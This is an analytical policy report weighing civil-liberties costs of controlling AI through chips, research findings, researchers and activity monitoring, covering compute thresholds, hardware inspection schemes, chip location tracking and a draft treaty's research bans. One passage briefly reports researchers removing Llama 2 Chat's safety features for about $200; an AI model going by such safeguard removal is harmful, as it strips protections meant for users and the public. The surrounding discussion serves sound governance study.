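# The civil liberties costs of governing AI by controlling research, researchers and their activity

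## What can be controlled besides chips, and how to compare the intrusion

Most proposals for slowing or stopping the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) involve controlling the specialised chips that companies use to train their largest models. These chips are easy to find because they are scarce and kept together in large buildings. Chip rules would fail if somebody learned to build equally capable AI on ordinary computers. A government that still wanted to restrain AI would then have to control research findings, the people who produce them, and what those people do on their computers. Such controls would affect civil liberties that chip rules mostly don't. Writers disagree about whether a free society should ever accept them, and many doubt that it will face the choice.

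### What goes into an AI system

Today's leading AI systems come from deep learning, in which a program learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The program is a network of simple units, and each connection between units has a strength called a weight. Training adjusts the weights slightly whenever the network makes a mistake, over billions or trillions of examples. The resulting numbers are the model weights. People can read source code, the form in which they write programs, but nobody can read model weights as statements.

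*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper on chips as a point of control, lists three technical inputs to AI development, plus the skilled people who bring them together. Data is the text, images and other material from which the model learns. The algorithm is the design of the network and the method for adjusting its weights. Training compute is the amount of calculation training takes, which researchers count in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A better algorithm gets more capability out of the same data and chips. The transformer, the network design behind most current models, was a new idea from researchers who had about as much data and compute as their predecessors.

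Training has two main stages. The first, pre-training, uses huge amounts of varied material and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science for policymakers. The second, post-training, refines the model for particular uses with far less computation. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reportedly spent about $10,000 post-training one of its models on the answers of a stronger one, though that sum excludes pre-training. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Using the finished model is called inference, and a single answer takes very little computation compared with training.

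### Four things a government can act on

Chip controls include export limits, chip registries, monitoring of large data centres, and checks on the customers of cloud companies, which rent out computing. In October 2022 the United States banned selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI. The rule exempted consumer devices such as gaming chips, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warned that consumer chips were becoming powerful enough to defeat the rule's purpose.

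Knowledge controls stop or delay the sharing of research findings, source code or model weights. An American example is the Invention Secrecy Act, which lets officials order an inventor to keep a patent application secret. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list it among the precedents for protecting "algorithmic secrets", the training methods that a rival or a criminal could copy. Limits on training do not restrict the use of a model once its weights have got out. According to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the top openly released models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a disk from any electronics shop.

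People controls are rules on who may do AI research or have access to it, and on where those people may travel or work. A mild version would offer incentives, like those given to former Soviet scientists to keep away from nuclear technology, which Barnett and Scher suggest studying. A stricter version, which Barnett describes as one way to enforce limits on research, would have governments keep track of AI researchers and interview them regularly about their work. He notes that this would work less well if researchers moved to countries that refuse to cooperate. Governments could easily respond by restricting travel too.

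Activity monitoring means observing what people do on devices, networks or AI services in order to find forbidden research. Barnett gives the example of internet providers looking for suspicious data transfers to detect distributed training, in which small groups of chips in different places train one model together over a network. This report classes monitoring inside a large data centre as a chip control, because it covers the machines of a few big firms, but would class the same software on a student's laptop as activity monitoring.

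Both of these papers come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt frontier AI development. Even the institute has only sketched the alternatives to chip controls. Barnett and Scher concede that very little work exists on these alternatives, and much of their own discussion lists questions for others to answer.

### The cheap-training premise

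Frontier models, the most capable of their time, take enormous compute to train. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public databases on the industry, estimates that the largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It also estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. The largest AI data centre in its records has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre AI chip. A high-end gaming card of 2023, Nvidia's RTX 4090, performs about 8.3 × 10¹³ operations a second, so one card running continuously at that rate would need some 190,000 years to do the arithmetic that went into Grok 4.

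Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like learning, thinks nearly all of that computation is avoidable. He expects that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will never do everything humans can, and that someone will eventually find a different and much more efficient algorithm. In his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that AI of human level and speed "will require not a data center, but rather something like one consumer gaming GPU" (a graphics chip). His estimate covers training the AI from scratch as well as running it.

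Byrnes gives his reasoning for the guess in an earlier essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. He estimates that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ signals pass through the brain's synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, every second. He allows one arithmetic operation per signal, which gives at most 10¹⁴ operations a second, close to the speed of the RTX 4090. He expects the true requirement to be lower, because a program that uses the brain's principles need not imitate each nerve cell. Memory could still be an obstacle, so he also estimates that a brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of what it has learned, which he later raised to 100 after a reader reminded him of people who memorise thousands of books. On these grounds he gave a 75% chance that one gaming computer of 2023 could run a human-level system.

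The argument is weaker for training a system than for running one. Byrnes observes that turning a newborn into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as one year of the engineer's adult work. If AI had a similar ratio, hardware good enough to run such a system would be good enough to train it. At his upper bound, training would take something like twenty years on one card or one year on twenty cards, and no rule aimed at data centres would apply to either. But Holden Karnofsky, who seems to have extrapolated from language models, put the same ratio at several hundred million. Byrnes admits that he has no great explanation for the gap.

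The same essay includes higher estimates. Jacob Cannell, who also writes about brains and AI, argued that training would take around 1,000 GPUs, because of memory. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a median of 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second just to run an AI on a par with humans, which would take several thousand gaming cards. Cannell's number would put the project beyond a hobbyist's means, though it would still be tiny compared with a data centre of 700,000 GPUs.

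Most people in the field disagree with a much earlier step in Byrnes's argument. He estimates that probably more than 95% of those who work on AI safety and governance think language models are on a continuous path to superhuman ability. If they are right, dangerous AI would depend on big data centres after all. One reader who replied to *Foom & Doom 1* gave a technical reason to side with the majority. Researchers have built several rivals to the transformer that match it without substantially beating it, which suggests that most progress comes from scale rather than clever design. Another reader answered that these designs may all hit the same ceiling because they share a general approach. That is a fair answer, but it shows only that Byrnes could still be right.

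Another objection, made in a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, is that even if a brain-like algorithm needed little compute, it would probably perform better still with 10²⁶ FLOP of training on the best data. The firms with data centres would then stay ahead, and rules on chips would still constrain the most powerful systems. Byrnes had considered something close to this in 2023. He responded that a system's ability to make a pandemic, for example, depends on how capable it is and not on whether a better one exists elsewhere, and he doubted that the owners of the better system would use it to protect everybody else.

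Nobody has shown a learning algorithm of this kind, and the comparison with the brain supports at most the claim that one could exist, not that anybody will find it soon. Gradual improvements in algorithms could have the same effect more slowly. Barnett cites estimates that they cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If such rates continued, then in roughly three to eleven years a single RTX 4090 could train a model equal to Grok 4 in one year. It is far from certain that they will continue, and Grok 4's level of ability may not be the one to worry about. Barnett considers a new kind of AI that needs far less compute the more speculative route, but he thinks that control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

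People who believe training is cheap do not necessarily support these controls. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of people around the world will be able to use the method once it is known. He thinks the dangerous work is researchers testing small models and posting the results on public websites, and he considers regulation of that work so unlikely that he calls discussing it a waste of time. In 2023 he wrote that the technology would be ungovernable without extraordinary measures "like totalitarian-level surveillance".

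### Four rights at stake

Free expression is the freedom to publish and receive information and ideas. Knowledge controls restrict it directly, since a research paper is a piece of writing and source code may be too.

Privacy protects people's homes, messages, devices and personal records from state intrusion without good cause. Monitoring people's activity is the obvious threat, but officials also intrude on privacy when they interview someone about their work and contacts.

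Due process is the right to fair treatment when the state takes away something such as a person's liberty, job or licence. In practice, it means people learn what the state has decided and why, and can contest the decision before somebody impartial.

Academic freedom is scholars' freedom to choose their questions, teach, and publish what they find without government direction. It overlaps with free expression but also covers decisions that are not speech, such as whom a laboratory admits.

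### Five questions for comparing two controls

A list of rights does not settle which of two controls is worse, since nearly all of them touch more than one right. These questions make the comparison more definite:

1. How many people who have done nothing wrong does the control touch?
2. What does it forbid them to do, or reveal about them?
3. Does it act before or after a wrong?
4. Does the person affected get notice, reasons and an appeal?
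5. Can the control be ended?

No court applies the five in this form. This report derived them from legal tests that later sections explain, including proportionality, the European test of whether an interference with a right goes further than its aim justifies. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* recommends similar guardrails for chip rules: leave small-scale computing alone, act in advance only where the risk justifies it, protect privacy, revisit the rules periodically and attach procedural safeguards. If training took little computing power, the first guardrail would fail, because the government would have to control small-scale computing.

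The regular interviews seem to affect few people at present, since Barnett thinks that relatively few researchers can advance the frontier. If tens of thousands of people could, the programme would be far larger, and officials would have to investigate many more people to work out whom to interview. Monitoring internet traffic covers every subscriber from the first day, but it may reveal less about each of them if the provider records only the size and timing of transfers. An interviewer can ask about unpublished ideas and colleagues.

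Interviews with researchers and network filtering both act before anyone has done wrong. A researcher called to an interview at least knows about it and can bring a lawyer if the rules allow one, while a subscriber may never find out that a program has flagged their connection. Interviews are also easier to end. A government can cancel them quickly, but filtering equipment inside the network can stay in place after its original purpose has lapsed and be used for another.

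Which control is more intrusive depends on the question asked, and the yardstick doesn't combine the answers into an overall score. Someone who cares most about the number of innocent people affected will object more to the traffic monitoring, but the interview, though narrower, may well be worse for a researcher whose visa or job depends on it.

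## The case for controlling chips because it spares individuals

Most proposals for restraining AI start with chips, partly to protect civil liberties. A state that can stop a dangerous training run by monitoring machines has less reason to monitor people. The technical half of this argument comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Girish Sastry and colleagues, which compares compute with the other things an AI developer needs.

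"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" (2024) argues that compute is well suited to regulation for four reasons. It is detectable, because a large training run takes thousands of chips in a building that needs a lot of power and cooling. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two people cannot use the same capacity at once. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. Finally, few companies supply it. TSMC in Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces.

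Data and algorithms are much harder to control than chips. Once a paper is online, readers can easily copy it, and taking down the original doesn't remove the copies. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Skilled people are hard to count and compare, and Sastry and colleagues also argue on moral grounds that people's privacy and freedom of thought and association should limit what governments do to control talent.

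A frontier training run needs all these inputs, so a government can stop it by controlling one of them and leaving the rest alone. If the government chooses chips, its inspectors visit data centres and don't need to enter homes, read unpublished papers or ask researchers who they talk to.

Chip controls compare well with controls on people on most of the five questions in the previous section. They apply to few parties, mostly companies that know about the inspection and can afford lawyers. They do less well on whether the control can end. Sastry and colleagues point out that limits built into hardware stay with a chip for its whole life, whoever owns it.

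### How inspectors could check a training run

The argument depends on being able to learn from the hardware what its owner did with it. Shavit (2023) designed a way to do this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip, would freeze the chip at random moments and copy whatever part of the model's weights was in its memory. The owner would keep the copy, and inspectors would get only a hash, a short fingerprint that no altered copy would match. The timing has to be random because an owner who could predict it could swap in innocent weights just beforehand.

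The developer would also keep a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. When inspectors found a hash on a chip, the developer would have to produce a transcript that leads to weights matching it. Faking one should be very difficult, because the data and settings determine the weights almost completely. A genuine transcript would show how much compute the run took and whether the training data included code for cyberattacks. Shavit wants inspectors to confirm such facts without seeing the data or the model directly.

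Governments would track chips from the factory so that nobody could hide a few thousand of them. Inspectors would choose chips at random from an owner's stock, match the serial numbers, read the hashes and check for tampering.

Random sampling keeps the number of inspections low. Suppose the legal limit is about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a company with 100,000 H100s secretly continues a run past it, doing as much computation again over the following year. The extra computation would occupy about 4,000 chips at full speed, or 4% of the stock. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, a chip in the forbidden run has a 95% chance of holding at least one from the past month. Inspecting one chip at random therefore has a little under a 4% chance of finding evidence. On Shavit's figures, sixty inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching the company.

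Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors would be enough to catch training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021. Smaller runs are far harder to find. If the limit were the compute used for GPT-3, a 2020 language model, catching them would take about 24,000 inspections a year at a single company.

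The design has open problems. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features, and firmware has no straightforward way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Shavit would therefore exempt some chips until someone finds a way to do this. The design covers only data-centre hardware. Enforcing rules on every small model would mean policing people's own computers, which Shavit calls "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

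### How many people a threshold reaches

A compute threshold is the amount of computation or hardware above which a rule applies. The level a government chooses determines whether the rule affects a handful of firms or millions of people.

A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Sastry and colleagues calculated in 2024 that renting that much compute would cost at least $100 million, more than any university laboratory or start-up could pay. They estimated that the organisations at the frontier of AI development number in the tens.

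Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a much lower limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a university department or a small company could own that many.

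The number of owners this would affect can be estimated from Shavit's projection of a future world stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, or 30 million H100-equivalents. If 95% of these were in large data centres and the rest were in clusters just over the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, the remaining 1.5 million would make up about 94,000 clusters. A limit of 8 would double that.

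The RTX 4090 gaming card has roughly a twelfth of the speed that Shavit gives for an H100, though the ratio is loose because the two figures use different number formats. If one person in a thousand worldwide owned a card that fast, a rule covering single cards would apply to about eight million people.

| The rule applies from | Same capacity in RTX 4090 cards | Estimated reach, worldwide | What the estimate assumes |
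|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 38,000 running for a year | Tens of companies | Every frontier developer of 2024 trains at this scale |
| 16 H100-equivalents | About 190 | Up to 94,000 clusters | 5% of the projected stock is outside large data centres |
| 8 H100-equivalents | About 95 | Up to 188,000 clusters | The same |
| One high-end gaming card | 1 | About 8 million people | One person in a thousand owns one |

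The figures for reach are all estimates, and the 5% and the one in a thousand are guesses that could each be off by a factor of several. But the difference between tens of companies and millions of people is too large for better data to eliminate. The kind of owner also changes, from corporations with compliance departments to individuals with a computer at home.

The table counts only those who would have to comply, but to find people who don't, a government has to look at many others. Scher and colleagues would have police and intelligence agencies search for unregistered chips, including by monitoring power consumption, encouraging whistleblowers and making challenge inspections, which inspectors can demand at suspected sites. A building with 100,000 chips would be hard to hide, but sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts at full load, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car,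 so a search through electricity records would probably flag many innocent households. The claim that inspectors can leave homes alone is already weaker at a threshold of 16 chips than at one of 10²⁶ FLOP.

Even a limit of 16 chips may be too high for the treaty's purposes. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for those above 10²². Running at full speed, 16 chips would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only a week to reach 10²². Someone could therefore carry out a run that requires approval without seeking it, using hardware that the treaty leaves unmonitored. Closing that gap would mean lowering the hardware limit.

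### How a rule for data centres becomes a rule for personal devices

Better algorithms also lower the threshold for monitoring. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, and they conclude that the size of cluster worth monitoring must fall at the same rate. A threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would fall to about 5 after one year, fewer than 2 after two, and less than a single RTX 4090 after five. At a sixtyfold annual improvement, the top of the range that Barnett cites in *The Closing Window*, it would fall that far in less than a year and a half.

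The government could extend the rule to private life without announcing it, because officials would only have to lower a threshold to keep up with the technology. A chip registry that once listed data centres would then list gaming computers, and a random inspection would mean visiting somebody's home or searching their device, which the law generally protects more strongly than business premises. Scher and colleagues don't know whether monitoring consumer computers is possible, and they say it is "certainly not morally desirable".

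A supporter of chip controls might hope that they would also slow algorithmic progress, since researchers need chips for their experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this idea on 36 pre-training innovations used in two openly released models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or their predecessors. He estimated the total computation and hardware speed used to develop each innovation from its original paper, then asked how many of the innovations a cap on computing resources would have prevented.

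According to the summary in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), researchers developed around half of the innovations with less than 8 H100-equivalents. Scher says this is more than an average consumer owns but "small enough to be effectively undetectable". For example, by Barnett's figures, the transformer's inventors used eight chips with a combined speed of 8.5 × 10¹³ operations a second, about the same as one RTX 4090. That card could do the arithmetic for all the experiments in their paper in under a week.

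Several of the study's limits strengthen the case for chip controls. Barnett counted only published experiments, leaving out the failed attempts before them and later work to confirm that an idea still helps in a very large model. Scher cites industry researchers who say that many ideas succeed in small tests but fail at scale, so frontier researchers may need more hardware than the original papers suggest. Hardware requirements are also growing. If the trend continued, the median innovation of 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level might constrain research.

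On the other hand, people who could get only a few chips would use them more carefully and look for methods that need fewer. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and the evidence seems to support that modest claim. Anyone who wants to hold the threshold steady therefore has to consider restricting the research itself.

Limits on consumer graphics cards could be milder than monitoring. Shavit notes that Nvidia has used firmware to restrict cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards. A manufacturer can therefore limit what a card does without reporting anything about its owner. Sastry and colleagues discuss another method, slowing communication between a chip and any others outside a small approved group. Gamers would not be affected, since games do not benefit from large numbers of linked cards, but assembling a big cluster from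 shop-bought parts would be harder.

Neither method would do much if a single card were enough for forbidden training. A cap on communication between cards has no effect on a card that works alone. A firmware block would have to distinguish forbidden training from everything else people do on their cards, a problem Shavit left open for data-centre chips. The manufacturer would also have to stop owners from replacing the firmware on machines in their own homes.

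### What compute thresholds miss

Compute is only a proxy for danger, and a poor one for specialised models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train. The 2023 executive order tried to allow for this by setting a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. That threshold was 10²³, a thousand times below the general one, but a lower threshold also covers more harmless science.

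A limit on training compute does not cover what happens to a model after training, which can matter as much. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who used one GPU and $200 to remove the safety features of Llama 2 Chat, a model that anyone could download. Developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it compute for longer before it answers.

Defenders of thresholds can still reply that the most capable models will come from firms with huge data centres, which chip controls can reach. Sastry and colleagues add that frontier models have kept getting more expensive, even as any fixed level of ability gets cheaper to achieve.

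If, as Byrnes argues, certain abilities are dangerous in anyone's hands, the threshold only delays the danger until ordinary hardware can produce them. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to reach a dangerous level, so they suggest a cautious limit, which would apply to more AI users.

### Chip controls as surveillance

Critics object that chip controls are themselves a form of surveillance, and Sastry and colleagues concede much of this. Almost everything people do now involves a computer, so a record of computing can reveal their health, politics or private life.

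Identity checks on cloud customers are the simplest case. Under "know your customer" rules, borrowed from banking, a cloud company would have to verify the identity of anyone renting large amounts of compute and report it to the government. This would create a file on the customer, though the file would not have to include what they were computing.

Workload monitoring goes further, because it tries to establish what chips are computing, which may involve trade secrets or personal records. Sastry and colleagues call naive versions potentially disastrous for privacy and human rights. They also discuss chips that would stop working unless a regulator kept renewing a digital licence, and they warn that hackers or an abusive government could exploit this mechanism.

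Location reporting is the control closest to becoming American law. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a common method. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, and the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. The delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. A chip that belongs in Kuala Lumpur could not pass the test from Shenzhen, some 2,500 kilometres away. The test can tell one region from another, but it is far too imprecise to identify a street address.

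Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking American AI chips to China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Transformer contrasted his claim with a *Financial Times* investigation, which found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. An industry group that includes Nvidia also objected that chip tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. These objections concern whether the bill is necessary and workable, and neither shows that it would harm anyone's privacy.

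The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March 2026, but reports differ on what it approved. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), that version did not require companies to install location tracking or a remote off switch, and it let the commerce secretary waive some of the rules. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* cites a congressional press release according to which the bill does require location verification.

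By November the Senate had put the measure into its version of the annual defence bill, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December Maggie Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed sources, that congressional leaders had cleared it for the final bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has every year for half a century. Eastland wrote that the act directs the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. That choice may explain some of the earlier confusion.

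The same week, Nvidia undercut the argument that tracking cannot work by announcing that it would require neoclouds (specialist companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland reports that the software can track where processors are for US government audits.

The act would have little direct effect on individuals' privacy, because it covers advanced chips sent abroad, most of which belong to companies. The location of a rack in a Malaysian data centre reveals nothing about anyone's private life. But a gaming computer stays with its owner, so the same technique would show roughly where a person lives and when they move to another region. The worry is that once governments are used to chips that report their location, they will see extending the requirement to consumer graphics cards as a small step.

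### How far the safeguards reach

Sastry and colleagues answer the privacy objection mainly by narrowing the controls. Identity checks would apply only to customers who buy very large amounts of cloud compute for AI. The provider could rely on what it already knows from billing and operations, such as the hours used, the type of chip, and how the chips were connected. This safeguard looks adequate at a threshold near 10²⁶ FLOP, since the few customers above it are large businesses and nobody has to read their data.

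Some advocates of controlling chips hope for monitoring technology that would show a regulator only whether a computation complied with the rules, perhaps as a single bit. If it worked, it would answer most of the privacy objection, but they acknowledge that the methods need more research. Until those methods exist, regulators will have to choose between seeing more than they need and trusting what the company tells them. If a hospital rented space in a monitored data centre, its patients' privacy would depend on the quality of the software and the discretion of the inspectors, and the patients would probably never know that an inspection had taken place.

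The legal safeguards are more familiar. A statute could limit what information regulators may demand and from whom. Courts could review decisions, an inspector general could investigate abuses by the agency, and officials would have to publish reports and reconsider the thresholds at least once a year. These measures would give companies notice and a way to appeal, but their strength depends on the courts and legislature that uphold them, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that governments could use control over compute to entrench authoritarian rule. The annual review could also tighten the rules as well as loosen them, since officials might lower a threshold that no longer catches dangerous models or raise one that has become needlessly strict.

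The safeguard that matters most to individuals is the exclusion of small-scale computing. It protects people completely if legislators keep to it, because a chip rule that exempts home computers gives officials no reason to inspect them. It is also the safeguard that would fail if dangerous models became cheap enough to train at home. Sastry and colleagues accept that people might one day train such models on gaming cards, but they do not propose regulating home computers. They would have governments rely on other tools, and use the large data centres they can still regulate to develop defences before then. This approach would leave individuals alone, but it would not stop them from training dangerous models.

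## The case that research and researchers must be controlled too

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who drafted the treaty on chips, do not expect chip controls alone to work for long. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a dangerous model needs, so they conclude that a lasting halt must cover research as well. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and defend them only as necessary for a halt.

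### Why a lasting halt would cover research

If a treaty limits only compute, researchers can still develop better algorithms that need less of it. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train, ten times the ceiling in the draft treaty. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the same model could be trained under the ceiling in a little over two years. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

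Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps, which would give officials less time to adjust than steady progress does. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years' worth of average progress, and another discovery of that size could come with little warning. Researchers might also succeed with an approach other than deep learning, as Byrnes expects, and the treaty's limits on compute would probably stop working if they did. Governments could not undo any of these advances, because they can seize chips but cannot make people forget a method. Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

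The argument seems sound, but it applies only to people who want a halt lasting years. A government that wanted a six-month delay, or wanted to know who was training large models, could manage with chip rules alone. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, because they think nobody knows how to make superintelligent AI safe. A cap on chips would not stop the research for that long, since many past innovations needed very few chips, as Barnett found.

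### What the draft treaty would forbid

The draft covers training methods that would greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the compute it needs. It also covers methods for training across scattered machines, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, stays legal.

An international body would sort the research it covers into two classes, controlled and prohibited. Scientists could carry on with controlled research, but their governments would have to monitor it and make it available to the body for review. Governments would have to prevent prohibited research. Scher's later work uses "restricted research" only for the prohibited class.

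Researchers could find it hard to tell exempt work from forbidden work. A team building a program to read X-rays would be doing permitted work, but if it noticed that its training method let any model learn with a tenth of the computation, it would have made a forbidden discovery by accident. Under the draft, each country would set up a secure channel for reporting and containing such discoveries. The team could keep working on X-rays, but it presumably could not publish the method.

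The draft would also require states to stop people from helping with prohibited research, including by funding, supervising, teaching or publishing. The international body could revise the categories as the technology changed, or when researchers asked it to. This flexibility is probably necessary, but it means a doctoral student could not be sure a legal project would stay legal until the thesis was finished.

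Each country would need an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punishes violations. Scher and colleagues say the penalties may need to be severe, and in a footnote they suggest states might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, watch where they worked, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. If the treaty's executive council agreed to inspect a suspected site, the host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, and officials could inspect anyone who left in the meantime. The articles on research don't mention any way for an individual to appeal a finding or penalty, so that protection would depend on each country's courts.

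### Ten ways to check on researchers

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher lists 28 measures for checking compliance. Some target secret projects, and others apply to organisations that declare themselves, to monitored chips, or to the spread of dangerous models and methods. He warns that some are not ready for use and that others may prove undesirable on closer inspection.

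The table orders ten of the measures from least to most intrusive, based mainly on how much each reveals and whether the person affected knows about it. Scher does not specify most of the legal procedure, so the entries on notice, appeal and ending are judgements about how such measures would probably work.

| Measure | Whom it touches | What it reveals or forbids | Notice and appeal | How easily it ends |
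|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower channels | People whom an informant reports | What the informant knows | Depends on the investigation that follows | Easily |
| Signed attestations | Several employees per organisation | Whether they will vouch that no forbidden work is going on | Signatories know | Easily |
| Automated code review | Staff of declared organisations | Possible violations, if it works as intended | Staff know, but may struggle to contest a flag | Fairly easily |
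| Resident auditors | The same staff | Daily work | Staff know | Easily |
| Pre-publication review | Authors in high-risk fields | Unpublished results, and it can stop their release | Authors know, but need a right of appeal | Easily, though delayed work may lose its value |
| Employee-monitoring software | Staff of declared organisations and high-risk researchers | What they do on work devices | Staff know about the software, but not when someone looks | Records may remain |
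| Secured workplaces | The same people | Movements and network use; it forbids personal devices | Staff know | Slowly, since work depends on the buildings |
| Polygraphs | High-risk researchers and some officials | Bodily reactions to questions | Subjects know, but cannot easily rebut a result | Results may stay on file |
| Sting operations | People whom undercover agents approach | Willingness to join a secret project | None until the agents reveal themselves | Case by case |
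| Intelligence searches for unknown projects | Potentially anyone | Messages, payments and contacts | Usually none | With difficulty, since agencies keep the tools and the data |

Whistleblower channels do best on the remaining question, whether a measure acts before or after a wrong, because they start from somebody's evidence, while most of the other measures examine people whom nobody suspects. They have also worked elsewhere. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Attestations are also cheap and intrude little, but Scher expects them to be useless against a highly competent adversary.

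The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, which is a precedent for resident AI auditors. But AI auditors would be more intrusive than the comparison suggests, because they would have to check which ideas people were pursuing, while nuclear inspectors mainly check whether a reactor is running safely.

Pre-publication review lets reviewers forbid publication as well as learn what researchers are doing, and in the United States it would run into constitutional limits on prior restraint (government orders that block speech before publication). Many computer scientists also develop their code in public, and Scher accepts that this would have to change in high-risk areas.

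Companies already use monitoring software on their own staff, but under Scher's scheme outside inspectors would oversee it. He suggests combining the software with rooms like those where officials handle secret documents, with no phones allowed and doors that log researchers' movements. Polygraphs could be another check. Scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening, but Scher thinks even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. An honest but nervous researcher would then face an investigation with no other evidence against them.

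The most intrusive measures target secret projects. In a sting, agents would pretend to recruit for such a project and arrest anyone who agreed to join. In an intelligence search, the agency does not yet know whom it is looking for, so it has to examine many people's communications and finances to find the few worth following. Apart from whistleblower channels, the milder measures work only on organisations that have declared themselves and let inspectors in.

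### Who would count as a relevant researcher

Scher and colleagues hope to limit the burden by monitoring only a small number of people. They counted 2,708 names on the technical reports and contributor lists of six leading AI developers. Allowing for companies that publish no such lists, they estimated that top AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff. The number critical to frontier work is probably in the hundreds. David Luan, who headed an Amazon research laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a very large budget.

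Wider definitions give much larger numbers. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, around a million work for the main AI hardware companies, and millions or tens of millions know at least the technical basics. In his later catalogue, Scher estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of relevant researchers. That is a reasonable estimate of how many people advance today's language models, but the draft treaty could cover more. It covers chip design and leaves room to restrict other approaches, such as brain-inspired AI, which would bring in some neuroscientists. If Byrnes is right about cheap training, the dangerous discovery might come from someone no AI company has ever employed.

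The size of the group screened also affects how many innocent people fall under suspicion. Suppose officials screen 50,000 researchers, of whom 500 are doing forbidden work. If the screening catches 90% of the guilty and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, officials must investigate 450 guilty people and about 2,500 innocent ones. Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, had 8 million users in 2025. At the same error rates, screening all of them for the same 500 offenders would flag about 400,000 innocent people, almost 900 for every offender caught. These error rates are invented, but at any given rate, the number of false alarms grows with the number of people screened.

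### What a ban might achieve by itself

Scher also guesses that criminalizing the research would cut total effort on frontier AI to about 1–10% of its earlier level, because most researchers want legal jobs and investors would avoid a banned field. He calls the estimate informal and speculative, and says it depends on whether people believe the law will be enforced.

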